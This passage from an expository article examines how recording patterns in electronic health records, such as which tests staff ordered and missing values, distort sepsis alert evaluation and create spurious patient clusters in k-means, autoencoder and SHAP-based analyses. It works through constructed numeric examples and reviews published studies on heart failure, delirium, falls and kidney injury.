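Suppose the hypothetical surgical patient's doctor orders the blood culture at 8 p.m., the model raises an alert at 9 p.m., and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 11 p.m. Researchers could truthfully report that the alert came two hours before sepsis, even though it came an hour after the doctor's order. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can predict an event perfectly and long in advance, yet raise every alert after clinicians have recognized the problem.

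They set a higher standard for claims that a model detected a change before the doctors did, requiring reviewers to establish, independently of the model, that the change was detectable at the time. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery using only what was in the record by 6 a.m., without knowing who later had complications.

For the hypothetical patient, such reviewers might find nothing unusual at 2 p.m. and a clear departure from normal recovery at 4 p.m. An alert at 6 p.m. would support the claim, because the change was already visible and staff had not yet ordered the culture. An alert at 1 p.m. would count as a forecast, and one at 3 p.m. could not be classified. The test would need to hide alerts from staff, since an alert could change when they order the culture.

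Yang and colleagues have not applied the framework to data, and they leave open how much the reviews would cost and how reliable they would be. Passing would show only that a model was ahead of the chosen proxy for a doctor's first worry, because records cannot show for certain when that worry began.

### Patients who get fewer tests

Unequal access to care can make test orders a less reliable sign of illness, which can harm patients who go untested. Suppose a second hospital admits the same 1,000 patients but can afford only half as many lactate tests. Its doctors test 40% of the severely ill and 5% of the rest. Of the 120 patients tested, 25 die (still 20.8%), so the model appears accurate for them. Of the 880 untested patients, 55 die (6.3%), but the model predicts 3.9%. The model rates 55 of the 80 patients who die as low risk, compared with 30 of 80 at the first hospital, and its AUROC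 falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

The same arithmetic applies if one hospital tests some patients half as often as others who are equally ill. The model would then underestimate the risk of the patients tested less often. Access to care also affects the record before a patient reaches the hospital. Lasko and colleagues count the patient's decision to seek care among the choices that determine what data exist. A missing cholesterol result may mean that a doctor saw no need for the test, or that the patient could not get an appointment.

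In the first hour, the second Epic Sepsis Model's scores vary so much for patients without a complete blood count (a routine blood test) that Epic recommends disregarding those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no result yet, so the published AUROC does not cover them. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30.1% in another. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, and a slow laboratory leaves more patients without a usable prediction.

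Yang and colleagues warn that a model's inputs may be missing where resources are scarce and support is most needed. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Wong and colleagues compared their model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it did not do much better or worse in any group than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. However, their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody investigated would be counted as not having it, and a low score for that patient would count as correct.

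## How recording patterns form clusters of patients

K-means groups patients purely by distance, so anything that separates two groups of records, including which tests staff ordered, can produce a cluster.

### When a test panel outweighs a disease

In this example with invented numbers, a hospital treats two equally common diseases, A and B. Staff give every patient two tests, and patients with A average 1.5 standard deviations higher on each than patients with B. Staff also order a panel of 12 other tests for half of the patients, regardless of disease, and those results average 0.8 standard deviations above normal. A researcher fills in the normal value of each panel test for patients who didn't have the panel.

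To get the squared distance between two points, k-means adds up the squared differences on every test. Between the center of the tested patients and the center of the untested ones, it is

12 × 0.8² = 12 × 0.64 = 7.68

and between the centers of the two diseases it is

2 × 1.5² = 4.5

Splitting patients into two equal groups lowers their average squared distance from their group's center by a quarter of the squared distance between the two centers. Splitting them by whether they had the panel lowers it by 1.92, while splitting them by disease lowers it by 1.125, so k-means with two clusters will split them by panel. The researcher might then report one subtype with 12 mildly abnormal results and another with normal ones.

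If results vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, about 11% of the tested patients would have results so close to normal that k-means would group them with the untested patients.

The size of the panel matters because k-means counts the decision to order it once for each of its 12 tests. With seven tests, the panel would contribute 4.48, almost the same as the disease. Rescaling each test to a standard deviation of 1 after filling the gaps makes the problem worse, because a column in which half the values are identical varies less and rescaling stretches it.

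The researcher can't tell from the table whether the split reflects illness, because that depends on the results the untested patients would have had. If those results would have been normal, the two groups differ physiologically. But if they would have averaged 0.5 standard deviations above normal, the true squared distance between the groups is only 12 × 0.3² = 1.08, and k-means would have found the two diseases in complete data.

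### Other ways to handle the gaps

Other ways of handling the missing panel give different distances in the same hospital:

| Handling of the missing panel | Tested and untested | Diseases A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the normal value | 7.68 | 4.5 |
| Fill in the normal value, then rescale | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Fill in the mean of the recorded results | 0 | 4.5 |
| Keep only whether each test is present | 12 | 0 |
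| Drop untested patients | – | 4.5 |

Filling in missing values with the mean gives the tested and untested patients the same center, so k-means separates the diseases. However, the untested patients now have identical values on all 12 tests, while the tested patients' values still vary. A Gaussian mixture can detect this difference because it describes each cluster by a bell-shaped distribution with its own center and width, fitted to make the data as probable as possible. At its center, a bell with a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten times as high as one with a standard deviation of 1, and over 12 tests the factor is a trillion. Giving the untested patients their own narrow cluster therefore increases the probability of the data much more than separating the diseases does.

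Hierarchical clustering has a similar weakness because it starts by joining the patients closest to each other. On the panel tests, the squared distance is zero between two untested patients and averages 24 between two tested patients.

When the researcher keeps only the mask, which records whether each test is present, the two diseases are impossible to tell apart. They differ only in the results of two tests, and every patient has both tests.

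Estimating missing values from a patient's other results can preserve real clusters better than filling in the median. Ulloa, Basile and colleagues (2018), in *An Unsupervised Homogenization Pipeline for Clustering Similar Patients*, simulated three groups of 5,000 patients, deleted up to 80% of the values and filled the gaps in three ways. They then compressed the data with different methods and ran k-means. Filling in the median was consistently the worst way to recover the groups. Chained equations, which predict each missing value from the other columns, did best with all but one of the compression methods. Every combination of filling and compression methods did markedly worse when more than 60% of values were missing.

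The experiment deleted values at random, so the gaps were unrelated to a patient's group and no panel went missing as a whole. It therefore measures how gaps blur real clusters but can't show how often they create false ones.

Imputation can also add information to the data that the clustering is supposed to discover. Kulkarni, Martinson and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Clustering Approach for Identifying Inborn Errors of Immunity*, clustered 5,986 sets of immune cell counts from 2,174 patients, each with one of seven immune disorders. They estimated missing counts from other patients with the same disorder and in the same age group, then hid the diagnoses during clustering and checked how well the clusters matched them. The estimated counts therefore already contained information about the diagnoses. They also chose their clustering settings partly by how well the clusters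 matched the diagnoses.

Kulkarni and colleagues interpret the grouping of patients with the same disorder as a sign of biologically meaningful structure. This is plausible for immune disorders and immune cells, but the imputation may have produced some of the grouping. Repeating the analysis with values imputed without using the diagnosis would show how much.

### Leaving out patients with missing data

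Dropping the untested patients removes the false split in the constructed hospital, but the clusters then describe only the patients staff chose to test. If staff ordered the panel for 80% of patients with disease A and 20% of those with disease B, 80% of the remaining patients would have disease A, even though the two diseases are equally common.

Real filters can be much stricter. In *Mining Electronic Health Records to Investigate Effectiveness of Ensemble Deep Clustering*, Samad, Hou and Ghosh (2026) used data from All of Us, a large American research program. They excluded anyone missing more than 5% of values, which allowed each person at most one missing value among the 33 variables, and filled the remaining gaps with medians. After this filter and the removal of implausible values, 34% of patients with heart failure remained (6,201 of 17,994), compared with only 9% of people without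 cardiovascular disease (16,478 of 175,530).

Only 0.63% of the remaining values were missing, so the mask could hardly affect the distances, but it had already affected who was in the sample. Heart failure patients were almost four times as likely to stay in, as Rusanov and colleagues' results would suggest. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* warns that selecting patients for complete data tends to favor the less healthy, so the remaining people without cardiovascular disease may also have been unusually ill in other ways. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* examines how such filters can also change the racial and ethnic makeup of a sample.

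### Heart failure patients without blood tests

In *Enabling scalable clinical interpretation of machine learning (ML)-based phenotypes*, Parsons, Barlow and colleagues (2023) looked for subtypes of heart failure and stroke in records from two English hospital organizations, one in Oxford and one in London, and found a cluster of untested patients. The Oxford heart failure group had 1,430 patients with a first acute episode. The researchers applied two neural network methods to data from the hospital stay for that episode. They coded the data in three ways, one of which recorded only whether each item was present or absent.

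Ten analyses of the Oxford patients produced 72 clusters. To see what distinguished the clusters without comparing long lists of codes, the researchers used a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a more complicated one. Their surrogate was a decision tree that predicted a patient's cluster from a series of yes-or-no questions about the record. The questions near the top of such a tree separate the clusters most.

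In heart failure, blood sodium was one of the features that divided patients into clusters. Sodium is measured routinely, so Parsons and colleagues considered the split a likely sign of data bias. A cardiologist might mistake it for a clinical finding, because low sodium often accompanies severe heart failure.

In an analysis that produced six clusters, the patients in one cluster had no blood tests during the period. This probably explains the sodium split, since routine blood tests almost always include sodium. Clinical reviewers thought these patients were unlikely to have had acute heart failure, which normally calls for blood tests. Many had come in for day procedures such as a heart scan. The patients in this cluster were in the study because heart failure was the main diagnosis code for their visit.

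The clustering had therefore found a real difference between patients in why they had come to the hospital. The researchers had been looking for subtypes of acute heart failure, but the result was still useful because it exposed an error in how they had selected their patients.

The researchers removed these patients, edited the list of features and reran the analysis, which produced three clusters instead of six. Because they changed both the patients and the features, the drop doesn't show how many of the original clusters depended on missing blood tests. It also doesn't prove that the remaining three are disease subtypes.

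They also edited the stroke data. They removed, among other features, a procedure code for radiology that covered a single body area or took less than 20 minutes, because it describes the scan session and carries little information about the stroke. They combined several codes for scans of the brain's blood vessels into one feature, so that patients would no longer look different merely because staff had used different codes.

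A surrogate tree can reveal such problems only if a few questions are enough to describe the clusters. Parsons and colleagues measured how well their trees described the clusters by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group classified correctly, averaged across groups. It was 0.995 for three heart failure clusters in London. It was only 0.509 for a stroke cluster with high mortality in Oxford, so that tree could not have shown whether the cluster came from the recording pattern. The trees also used summaries of each stay, so they could not detect patterns over time.

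Parsons and colleagues call the editing somewhat subjective. A clinician who removes every feature that looks irrelevant may also remove an unexpected sign of disease.

Agreement between clustering methods does little to rule out a recording artefact. When the researchers combined their ten heart failure analyses, they found that different methods had produced similar groups. But all ten analyses used the same patients with the same missing data, so the similarity could also have come from how the data were recorded.

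### Short records and long records

Few studies compare clusters directly with the mask. Several of the same researchers had done so two years earlier with data from the same hospitals. In *Compensating trajectory bias for unsupervised patient stratification using adversarial recurrent neural networks*, Javer, Parsons and colleagues (2021) divided each patient's record into 90-day windows. They trained an autoencoder on data from 623,364 patients with any sign of cardiovascular disease or its treatment. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into an embedding and then reconstructs the record from it.

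The researchers gave all patients the same number of windows and filled the empty ones with fixed values, so that sequence length could not reveal how much data a patient had. However, the number of empty windows could still reveal it. When they ran k-means with six clusters on the embeddings of the Oxford heart failure patients, one cluster contained only patients with very short records, while two others contained patients with long ones.

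They then trained another model to predict each patient's cluster from nothing except which windows contained any data. Its average precision was:

| Part of the record | Average precision |
|---|---|
| From the heart failure admission onward | 0.64 |
| Only after that admission | 0.44 |
| The whole record | 0.49 |

The presence or absence of data in each window predicted the clusters much better than chance, with scores from 0.38 to 0.70 across both hospitals and both diseases. Guessing would score about 0.17 if all six clusters count equally. The presence or absence of data did not determine the clusters completely, so the content of the records probably mattered as well.

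Javer and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch between reconstructing records and finding subtypes. An autoencoder must encode a record's length to reconstruct it well, but a researcher looking for subtypes may not want patients grouped by length. A network that skipped the empty windows and received the time gaps instead had the same problem to a lesser degree.

A cluster of short records could combine patients whose records are short for different reasons. One group of heart failure patients had data in only one window, and Javer and colleagues infer that they went elsewhere for further treatment. Some may have died instead, since Parsons and colleagues report 516 deaths among the 1,430 Oxford patients. Others may have arrived shortly before the administrative cutoff in March 2020. Javer and colleagues also mention wards that don't record everything electronically and data lost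 when a hospital changes systems.

Patient embeddings can also be compared with visit counts. In *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), the main axis of a patient embedding correlated with the number of hospital visits (0.52), the number of diagnoses (0.65) and, most strongly, age (0.75). Older people tend to have more illnesses, visits and codes, so these correlations can't separate the effects of aging from those of recording. Comparing patients of the same age with similar illnesses would be more informative.

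A more common check is to compare clusters with diagnosis codes. *ICU-TSB* (Proios, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) did this for intensive care stays in three public databases. The best v-measure was 0.46, on a scale where 1 means clusters and codes match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The benchmark does not compare clusters with masks or visit counts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining structure comes from the recording pattern.

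A better match with the diagnosis codes would not rule out an artefact either, because doctors order tests according to the disease they suspect. For example, a cluster of patients with troponin results would match heart attack codes fairly well even if the clustering method never used the troponin values.

### Treatment, severity and the mask

Missing data can also mean that a patient did not receive a treatment. *MANNERS* (Bellmann, Nielsen and Breitfeld, 2026) trained an autoencoder on 29,439 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, all of patients with low blood pressure. The data covered 13 variables hourly for up to 48 hours, and some variables were missing up to 98% of their values. One variable was the infusion of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The network had to reconstruct both the recorded values and the mask that marks which values were recorded, so training directly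 rewarded it for storing the recording pattern in its embeddings.

The researchers plotted the embeddings with UMAP, a method that places patients on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. Three groups with almost no missing vasopressor data stood out. In two of them, many patients died, after very short stays in one group and very long stays in the other. Patients with little vasopressor data were mostly in the middle of the plot and mostly survived.

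Bellmann and colleagues interpret the three groups as patients who received vasopressors throughout their stay. If so, the mask for this variable largely records treatment. Doctors continue a vasopressor infusion when a patient's blood pressure would otherwise fall too low, so the groups probably reflect severe illness and the decision to treat it, as well as the way staff chart infusions. The plot doesn't show how much each of these contributes. All three groups have nearly complete vasopressor data, so the availability of that data can't explain why they are separate from one another. The groups also come from a UMAP plot, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

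When the researchers used the embeddings to predict survival, balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the mask and 0.65 without it, with the same imputation and error-averaging methods. Padding may explain part of this difference. The researchers padded stays shorter than 48 hours with missing values, so the mask shows when those stays ended. They define the outcome as survival through the first 48 hours, so any patient with data in the last hour must have survived. However, they also describe patients who died after very long stays, so the outcome may have included later deaths.

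Disease severity is just as hard to separate from how often data are recorded in outpatient care. *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a subgroup of asthma patients with signs of a particular type of inflammation and high use of healthcare and medication. People with poorly controlled asthma need more care, but each extra visit is also another opportunity to measure inflammation and record a high value. The case for a biological subtype would be stronger if the subgroup also appeared among patients with similar numbers of visits.

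### Six clusters in California, three in Boston

Clusters that depend on one hospital's recording habits may not reappear at another. In *Unsupervised Learning Approaches for Identifying ICU Patient Subgroups*, Mayne, Parsons and Mahdi (2024) tried to reproduce a 2017 study by Vranas and colleagues, who had found six groups of intensive care patients in 21 California hospitals. They built 16 similar features for patients in MIMIC-IV, covering the period from admission to what happened after discharge. They clustered a sample of 5,000 stays 1,000 times, each time using a random 80% of the stays and features, and looked for patients who were repeatedly grouped together.

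The researchers found three stable clusters. The largest, with 48% of stays, contained younger patients, 98% of whom went home. Another 34% of stays formed an older group, 97% of whom went to a skilled care facility. The remaining 18% were very ill, and 76% of them died within 30 days of admission. A division into six clusters was unstable, and they could not match the California clusters to their own, even by merging several into one.

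Mayne and colleagues conclude that intensive care units differ too much for a standard set of patient groups. They consider the data the only source of variation, because they copied the original method closely. But data from two hospital systems can differ because the patients differ or because staff record them differently, and the researchers did not test recording differences as a cause. Some of their own figures suggest that the features did not measure quite the same things:

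| Feature | California | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Need for surgery | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Discharged to a skilled care facility | 15.6% | 36.1% |
| Predicted hospital mortality | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| Actual hospital mortality | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Predicted mortality was twice as high in Boston as in the California study, but actual mortality was only slightly higher. Mayne and colleagues had to rebuild the severity score behind the prediction from individual test results, and they think this probably explains the difference. They also reduced nine discharge categories to three, and suspect that the California study counted as home some destinations they counted as skilled care. The Boston patients were also somewhat sicker, so differences in definitions are unlikely to explain everything.

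Such categories can have a large effect on distances. The researchers rescaled every feature to the same standard deviation, including those with only two possible values. After rescaling, two patients who differ only in that one went home and the other to a skilled facility have a squared distance of 8.3, slightly more than the whole 12-test panel contributes in the constructed hospital.

A do-not-resuscitate order adds even more to the distance between patients. Only 7% of the sample had one, and rescaling gives a rare feature a large weight, so the order alone adds 15.2 to the squared distance between a patient who has one and a patient who doesn't. About 55% of the values for resuscitation status were missing, and Mayne and colleagues assumed that these patients wanted full treatment, the medical default. If two patients had both refused resuscitation but staff recorded it for only one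 of them, the analysis would still add 15.2 to the squared distance between them.

The severity score fills in missing tests with normal results for patients at low risk of death and more severe results for patients at high risk. This can make the two groups look more different than they are. The original study used the same score, but the effect would vary with how many tests each hospital left out.

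An earlier study reported more encouraging results after applying a clustering model from one intensive care unit to patients in another. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a narrower test, because the model sorts new patients into its existing clusters whether or not those are natural groups in the new data. Researchers would have to compare the masks from California and Boston to find out whether recording differences caused the mismatch Mayne and colleagues found, but the California data are not public.

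## Clusters built on a prediction model's outputs or explanations

K-means does not weight differences between patients by how much they matter for health. In the earlier examples, it gave a 12-test panel more weight than a disease, and a do-not-resuscitate order even more. Some researchers therefore train a prediction model first and cluster patients by what drove its predictions, so that differences the model does not use have no effect on the clusters.

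The simplest version would group patients by predicted risk. But two patients can have the same risk for different reasons and need different care, so researchers cluster explanations of the predictions instead:

1. They train a model to predict an outcome, such as delirium after surgery.
2. For each patient, they compute SHAP values, which divide the prediction among the input features according to their contributions.
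3. They cluster the patients using the SHAP values in place of the original data.

Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, trace the approach to a 2021 study of COVID-19 symptoms.

### How SHAP values work

The SHAP calculation starts from the model's average prediction, adds a patient's features one at a time, and measures how much each changes the prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 8%. The model predicts 20% given only that the patient has a lactate order, 14% given only the patient's low blood pressure, and 30% given both. The lactate order adds 12 percentage points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after the blood pressure, so its SHAP value is the average, 14 points. Blood pressure gets 8 points by the same method. Together they make up the 22 points between the average prediction and this patient's.

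With more features, the calculation averages over every possible sequence. In an additive model such as a simple logistic regression, the sequence makes no difference on the log-odds scale, and the calculation reduces to

SHAP value = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

A feature with a coefficient of zero has a SHAP value of zero for every patient, so it cannot affect the clusters. All SHAP values also have the same unit, so the features don't need to be rescaled. Rescaling gave the rare do-not-resuscitate order so much weight.

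### Learning clusters and predictions together

SHAP clustering starts after the prediction model has been trained. *DICE* (Huang, Axsom and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network that learns embeddings, clusters and predictions together. An autoencoder turns each record into an embedding, and k-means groups the embeddings. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the patient's cluster and details such as age. Training adjusts the embeddings to improve both the reconstruction and the prediction, k-means regroups them, and the cycle repeats.

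DICE also pushes every pair of clusters to differ significantly in outcome. For each pair, it compares how well the logistic regression fits the outcomes with and without the distinction between the two clusters:

G = 2 × (log-likelihood with the distinction − log-likelihood without it)

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, G must exceed 3.84.

The argument for both approaches is that clusters found without an outcome may be of no use to a doctor. If two groups of heart failure patients differ only in details unrelated to their prognosis or treatment, the division doesn't help anyone choose a treatment. Huang and colleagues tested DICE on 1,585 heart failure patients, with discharge home as the outcome, and on 1,002 COVID-19 patients, with acute kidney injury as the outcome. The DICE clusters differed more in outcome than those from several other methods.

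However, a cluster can be relevant to the outcome and still reflect a recording pattern, because recording patterns predict outcomes. Splitting the 1,000 patients in the constructed hospital by whether they had a lactate order gives a G of 59, far above the required 3.84. The inputs for the heart failure patients were recorded diagnoses, medications and procedures, with the day of each, so the network also had access to how much staff had recorded and when. Because DICE has to reconstruct the records, it may also store their length, as Javer and colleagues' autoencoder did.

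### When a test order outweighs a test result

SHAP clustering can make a shortcut more prominent than it was in the original data. In this constructed example, a logistic regression predicts death from two unrelated inputs. The first is whether doctors ordered lactate, as they did for 240 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example. An order adds 1.86 to the log-odds of death. The second is a normally distributed laboratory value that every patient has, standardized to a standard deviation of 1, with a coefficient of 0.5.

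A patient with an order gets a SHAP value of 1.86 × (1 − 0.24) = 1.41 for it, and a patient without one gets −0.45. The difference is 1.86, whereas the SHAP values for the laboratory result have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

| | Original data | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between patients with and without an order | 1 | 1.86 |
| Standard deviation of the laboratory value | 1 | 0.5 |
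| Reduction in average squared distance, splitting by the order | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Reduction in average squared distance, splitting by the laboratory value | 0.64 | 0.16 |

With two clusters, k-means would therefore group patients by high or low laboratory values when run on the original data, but by whether doctors ordered a lactate test when run on the SHAP values.

These clusters are accurate as risk groups, since patients with a lactate order are more likely to die, but they are misleading as disease subtypes. Of the 240 patients with an order, 80 are not severely ill, and 40 severely ill patients are in the other cluster. The clusters also depend on the hospital's ordering habits. If lactate became part of the admission panel and the hospital kept using the old model and cluster centers, every new patient would be assigned to the high-risk cluster.

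Whether the shortcut determines the clusters depends partly on how the model spreads it across columns. Suppose doctors always order lactate as part of a 12-test panel, and the model gives each of the 12 indicators a coefficient of 0.155 instead of giving one of them 1.86. The predictions are the same, but the squared distance between tested and untested patients falls from 3.46 to 0.29, and k-means splits the SHAP values by the laboratory result rather than by whether patients were tested. A model may therefore use a recording pattern even when the clusters don't show an obvious one.

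### Delirium after surgery

Zheng and colleagues applied SHAP clustering to postoperative delirium, which is sudden confusion after an operation. They used the records of 3,118 patients aged 65 or over who had been in intensive care at a Zurich hospital. The outcome was a score above 3 on a delirium checklist at any point during a week in intensive care. The inputs were mostly summaries of measurements, such as the median, the near-lowest and near-highest values, and the typical deviation from the median. They started with 680 features and dropped those missing for more than half of the patients, which left 587.

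The best model reached an AUROC of 0.743. Clustering the original features showed no clear groups, but clustering the SHAP values gave four. The researchers chose that number using a statistical measure and advice from physicians, and describe three of the clusters as possible subtypes of delirium. In one, the sedative dexmedetomidine and low counts of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) influenced the predictions. In another, breathing rate and blood pressure were more important, and in the third almost every patient had dementia.

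The dementia cluster shows that the model learned one real risk factor, since dementia is well known to increase the risk of delirium. Zheng and colleagues regard the cluster as strong support for their method, but it provides little evidence about the other clusters. Dexmedetomidine, for instance, is a treatment that doctors choose based on the patient's condition.

Zheng, Schürch and colleagues (2024) give more detail about missing data in an earlier version of the study, *Clustering of Disease Trajectories with Explainable Machine Learning*. They filled gaps with the patient's last recorded value or, if there was none, the overall average. The inputs also included "measurement intensity", so the model had direct access to part of the recording pattern. The summaries can reveal more of this pattern, since a patient with only one result has no deviation from the median.

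The earlier version also reports laboratory tests separately for patients with and without delirium. During surgery, staff recorded all 15 listed tests in a larger share of the patients who later had delirium, but the average values did not differ significantly for any test. Four of them show the pattern:

| Test during surgery | Recorded, delirium | Recorded, no delirium | Median, delirium | Median, no delirium |
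|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 40.5% | 30.0% | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Creatinine | 32.5% | 21.9% | 89 | 94 |
| C-reactive protein | 32.3% | 21.4% | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Eosinophils | 30.3% | 21.1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Whether a patient had a white blood cell count taken during surgery predicts delirium with an AUROC of 0.55 on its own. The study's five models reached 0.55 to 0.58 using all the data from the operation. Long or complicated operations probably explain part of the link between testing and delirium, since they can prompt more tests and also raise the risk of delirium.

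The results of these four tests were missing for 67% to 76% of patients, so a filter on missing values would remove the results from the data. The filter might not remove a count of the tests, because an untested patient has a count of zero rather than a missing value.

After surgery, by contrast, nearly every patient was tested for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. The median level was 78.6 in patients with delirium and 45.6 in the others. The most important predictors in the combined model were bedside assessments of consciousness, sedation and self-care. The clusters therefore probably reflect the patients' condition to a considerable extent, but it is unclear how much the recording pattern added.

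### Why synthetic data and retraining do not settle it

To check whether the method can find true subtypes, Zheng and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial patients with 30 features each. Simple rules defined one group without the disease and three subtypes with it. For example, patients belonged to one subtype if feature 12 and at least one of features 10 and 11 were above 0.5. Twenty of the features were not used in any rule. The model was trained only to predict who had the disease, yet clustering its SHAP values recovered the subtypes almost perfectly, while clustering the original features did not.

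This is good evidence that the method can ignore irrelevant features. But the researchers drew every feature independently from the same normal distribution, and no values were missing. No doctors decided whom to test, so the data had no recording pattern for the model to learn. The researchers also defined the subtypes as different routes to the outcome, which is the structure that SHAP clustering is meant to find.

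The original features formed a single round cloud with no gaps, so clustering them failed. The SHAP values had gaps because the model learned the cutoffs in the rules, and a feature value just above a cutoff can get a very different SHAP value from one just below it. These gaps matched real subtypes in the artificial data, but in hospital data a model based on decision trees can produce similar gaps even when a disease varies smoothly. Clearly separated SHAP clusters therefore need not correspond to separate diseases.

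Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the delirium clusters were stable by training nine more models, with different random starting points and different divisions of the patients, and clustering the SHAP values of each. After they matched each new set of clusters to the original four, the median agreement was above 88%, so the clusters are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

A recording artefact would pass this test too, because all ten models learned from the same hospital's records. In the constructed example, k-means splits the SHAP values by whether lactate was ordered, as long as the coefficient for that order is above about 0.93. With 1,000 patients, random sampling would usually leave the coefficient between 1.4 and 2.3. Nearly every retrained model would therefore produce the same two clusters, and the agreement would be 100%, higher than in the delirium study.

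### Falls in a Berlin hospital

*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with data from 932,102 patients at a Berlin university hospital, 10,443 of whom fell during a stay. The researchers' model had an AUROC of 0.946. They computed SHAP values for 3,016 patients who fell and whom the model flagged, and used k-means to find nine clusters. They then assigned 9,139 flagged patients from a separate test set to the nearest cluster.

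Many of the clusters' leading features were records of care. A computed tomography (CT) scan and a code for complex treatment were each among the four leading features in seven of the nine clusters. Other leading features included early rehabilitation and a marker of movements between wards. The researchers warn against interpreting these features as causes of falls and propose using the clusters to prompt a clinical review.

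In each of two clusters, about 14% of patients fell, but rehabilitation stood out in one and complex treatment, including radiotherapy and chemotherapy, in the other. This difference might help a nurse decide what to check, such as mobility in the first group and fatigue or nerve damage in the second.

Nursing records were missing for 76% of patients in this hospital, mainly because staff had judged those patients fit enough at admission not to need a formal assessment. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues therefore measured how much the existence of these records alone contributed to prediction. Besides the AUROC, they used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes, across all possible alert thresholds, how many flagged patients actually fall. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.012.

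| Step | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Without nursing data | 0.944 | 0.273 |
| Adding whether each item was documented | +0.004 | +0.024 |
| Then adding the assessments themselves | +0.002 | +0.067 |

Knowing whether nursing records existed improved predictions slightly, and adding their content improved the AUPRC more. However, the comparison covers only nursing records, and most of the leading features came from procedures, which remained in the model throughout.

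The two groups' records also covered different periods, ending at the first fall for patients who fell and at discharge for the others. When the researchers used only the first 24 hours of each admission to predict later falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.798 and the AUPRC to 0.053. Part of the drop comes from having less data, and the 24-hour analysis counted admissions rather than patients. But the nine clusters came from the model that used the longer, unequal records, so they may partly reflect care accumulated during the stay.

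CT scans of the head raise a related concern because doctors often order them after a fall. Even a small error in the recorded times could place a scan before the fall that prompted it. The researchers used timestamps to exclude later entries, and nothing in the study shows that such errors occurred.

The researchers compared SHAP clustering with clustering on the original features by measuring how much the share of patients who fell varied between clusters. This share ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the SHAP clusters, a gap of 32.5 percentage points, compared with 7 to 11 points for the other methods. Two small clusters, with 253 of the 9,139 patients, account for most of this gap. Across the other seven SHAP clusters, the share ranged only from 12.5% to 18.8%.

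The comparison's design also favors SHAP clustering. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between their predicted risk and the average prediction, so clusters of SHAP values tend to differ in predicted risk. If the model is accurate, the clusters will also differ in actual falls, whether the model relies on signs of frailty or on how staff recorded care. The test patients were new to the model but came from the same hospital, and the check measured how many fell without examining why.

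Clustering only flagged patients can also hide a shortcut. If the lactate order were the only input in the constructed hospital, an alert threshold of 8% would flag only patients with an order. No cluster boundary could then separate patients with an order from those without, and the 30 patients who die without an order would be missing from the clusters. In Berlin, the model missed 714 of the 2,164 test-set patients who fell, so the clusters may not represent the reasons those patients fell.

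### Kidney injury and the nephrologists' verdict

An older study, *Interpretable machine learning-based individual analysis of acute kidney injury* (Sakuragi, Uchino and colleagues, 2024), did check SHAP clusters against causes. It followed 616 cancer patients in Kyoto who received immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. The model used 287 variables to predict kidney injury within seven days, with an AUROC of 0.880. The researchers clustered the 112 patients who developed kidney injury by their SHAP values from just before the first episode, and found four clusters.

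Three kidney specialists read the charts without seeing the model's results or one another's notes. From these reviews, each patient received one of six labels for the main cause, such as dehydration, a drug, or the wasting caused by advanced cancer (cachexia). The table shows the shares of patients with the three most common causes and the share who were in the hospital when the injury occurred:

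| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 13 | 30 | 39 |
| Drug-related | 23% | 46% | 33% | 18% |
| Cachexia | 20% | 8% | 17% | 36% |
| Low fluid volume | 30% | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| In the hospital | 10% | 46% | 23% | 92% |

The clusters reflected whether patients were in the hospital much more than why their kidneys had failed. None of the six causes differed significantly in frequency between clusters, but the share of inpatients did. Guessing the most common cause in each patient's cluster would be right for 39 of the 112 patients (35%), compared with 30 (27%) for always guessing a drug. Using the same method to guess whether each patient was in the hospital would be right for 93 (83%), compared with 60 (54%) without the clusters.

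Sakuragi and colleagues are more positive, reporting a clear trend in the causes within each cluster that was statistically significant in clusters 3 and 4. Judging from the published counts, they seem to have tested whether all six causes were equally common within a cluster. The causes were not equally common among the 112 patients as a whole, so even a random group of patients could produce a significant result. However, with only 13 to 39 patients per cluster, the study could easily have missed real differences in cause.

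The share of inpatients in a cluster could reflect how ill its patients were, which data were recorded for them, or both. Patients in cluster 4 had high levels of two blood markers of inflammation and tissue damage and the worst survival over the next 90 days, so they were probably sicker. But hospitals also record more about inpatients. Food intake was an important feature in clusters 2 and 4, which had the largest shares of inpatients, and staff probably chart meals mainly for patients in the hospital. The researchers chose a type of model that accepts missing values directly, so it has access to information about which values are missing. They acknowledge that differences in data availability may have affected the features' contributions.

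The specialists' review tested the clusters in a way that retraining and fall rates could not, because the causes came from outside the model and could have contradicted the clusters. The review was still not fully independent of the recording process, because the specialists worked from charts that may have lacked information and few patients with suspected drug damage had a kidney biopsy to confirm it.

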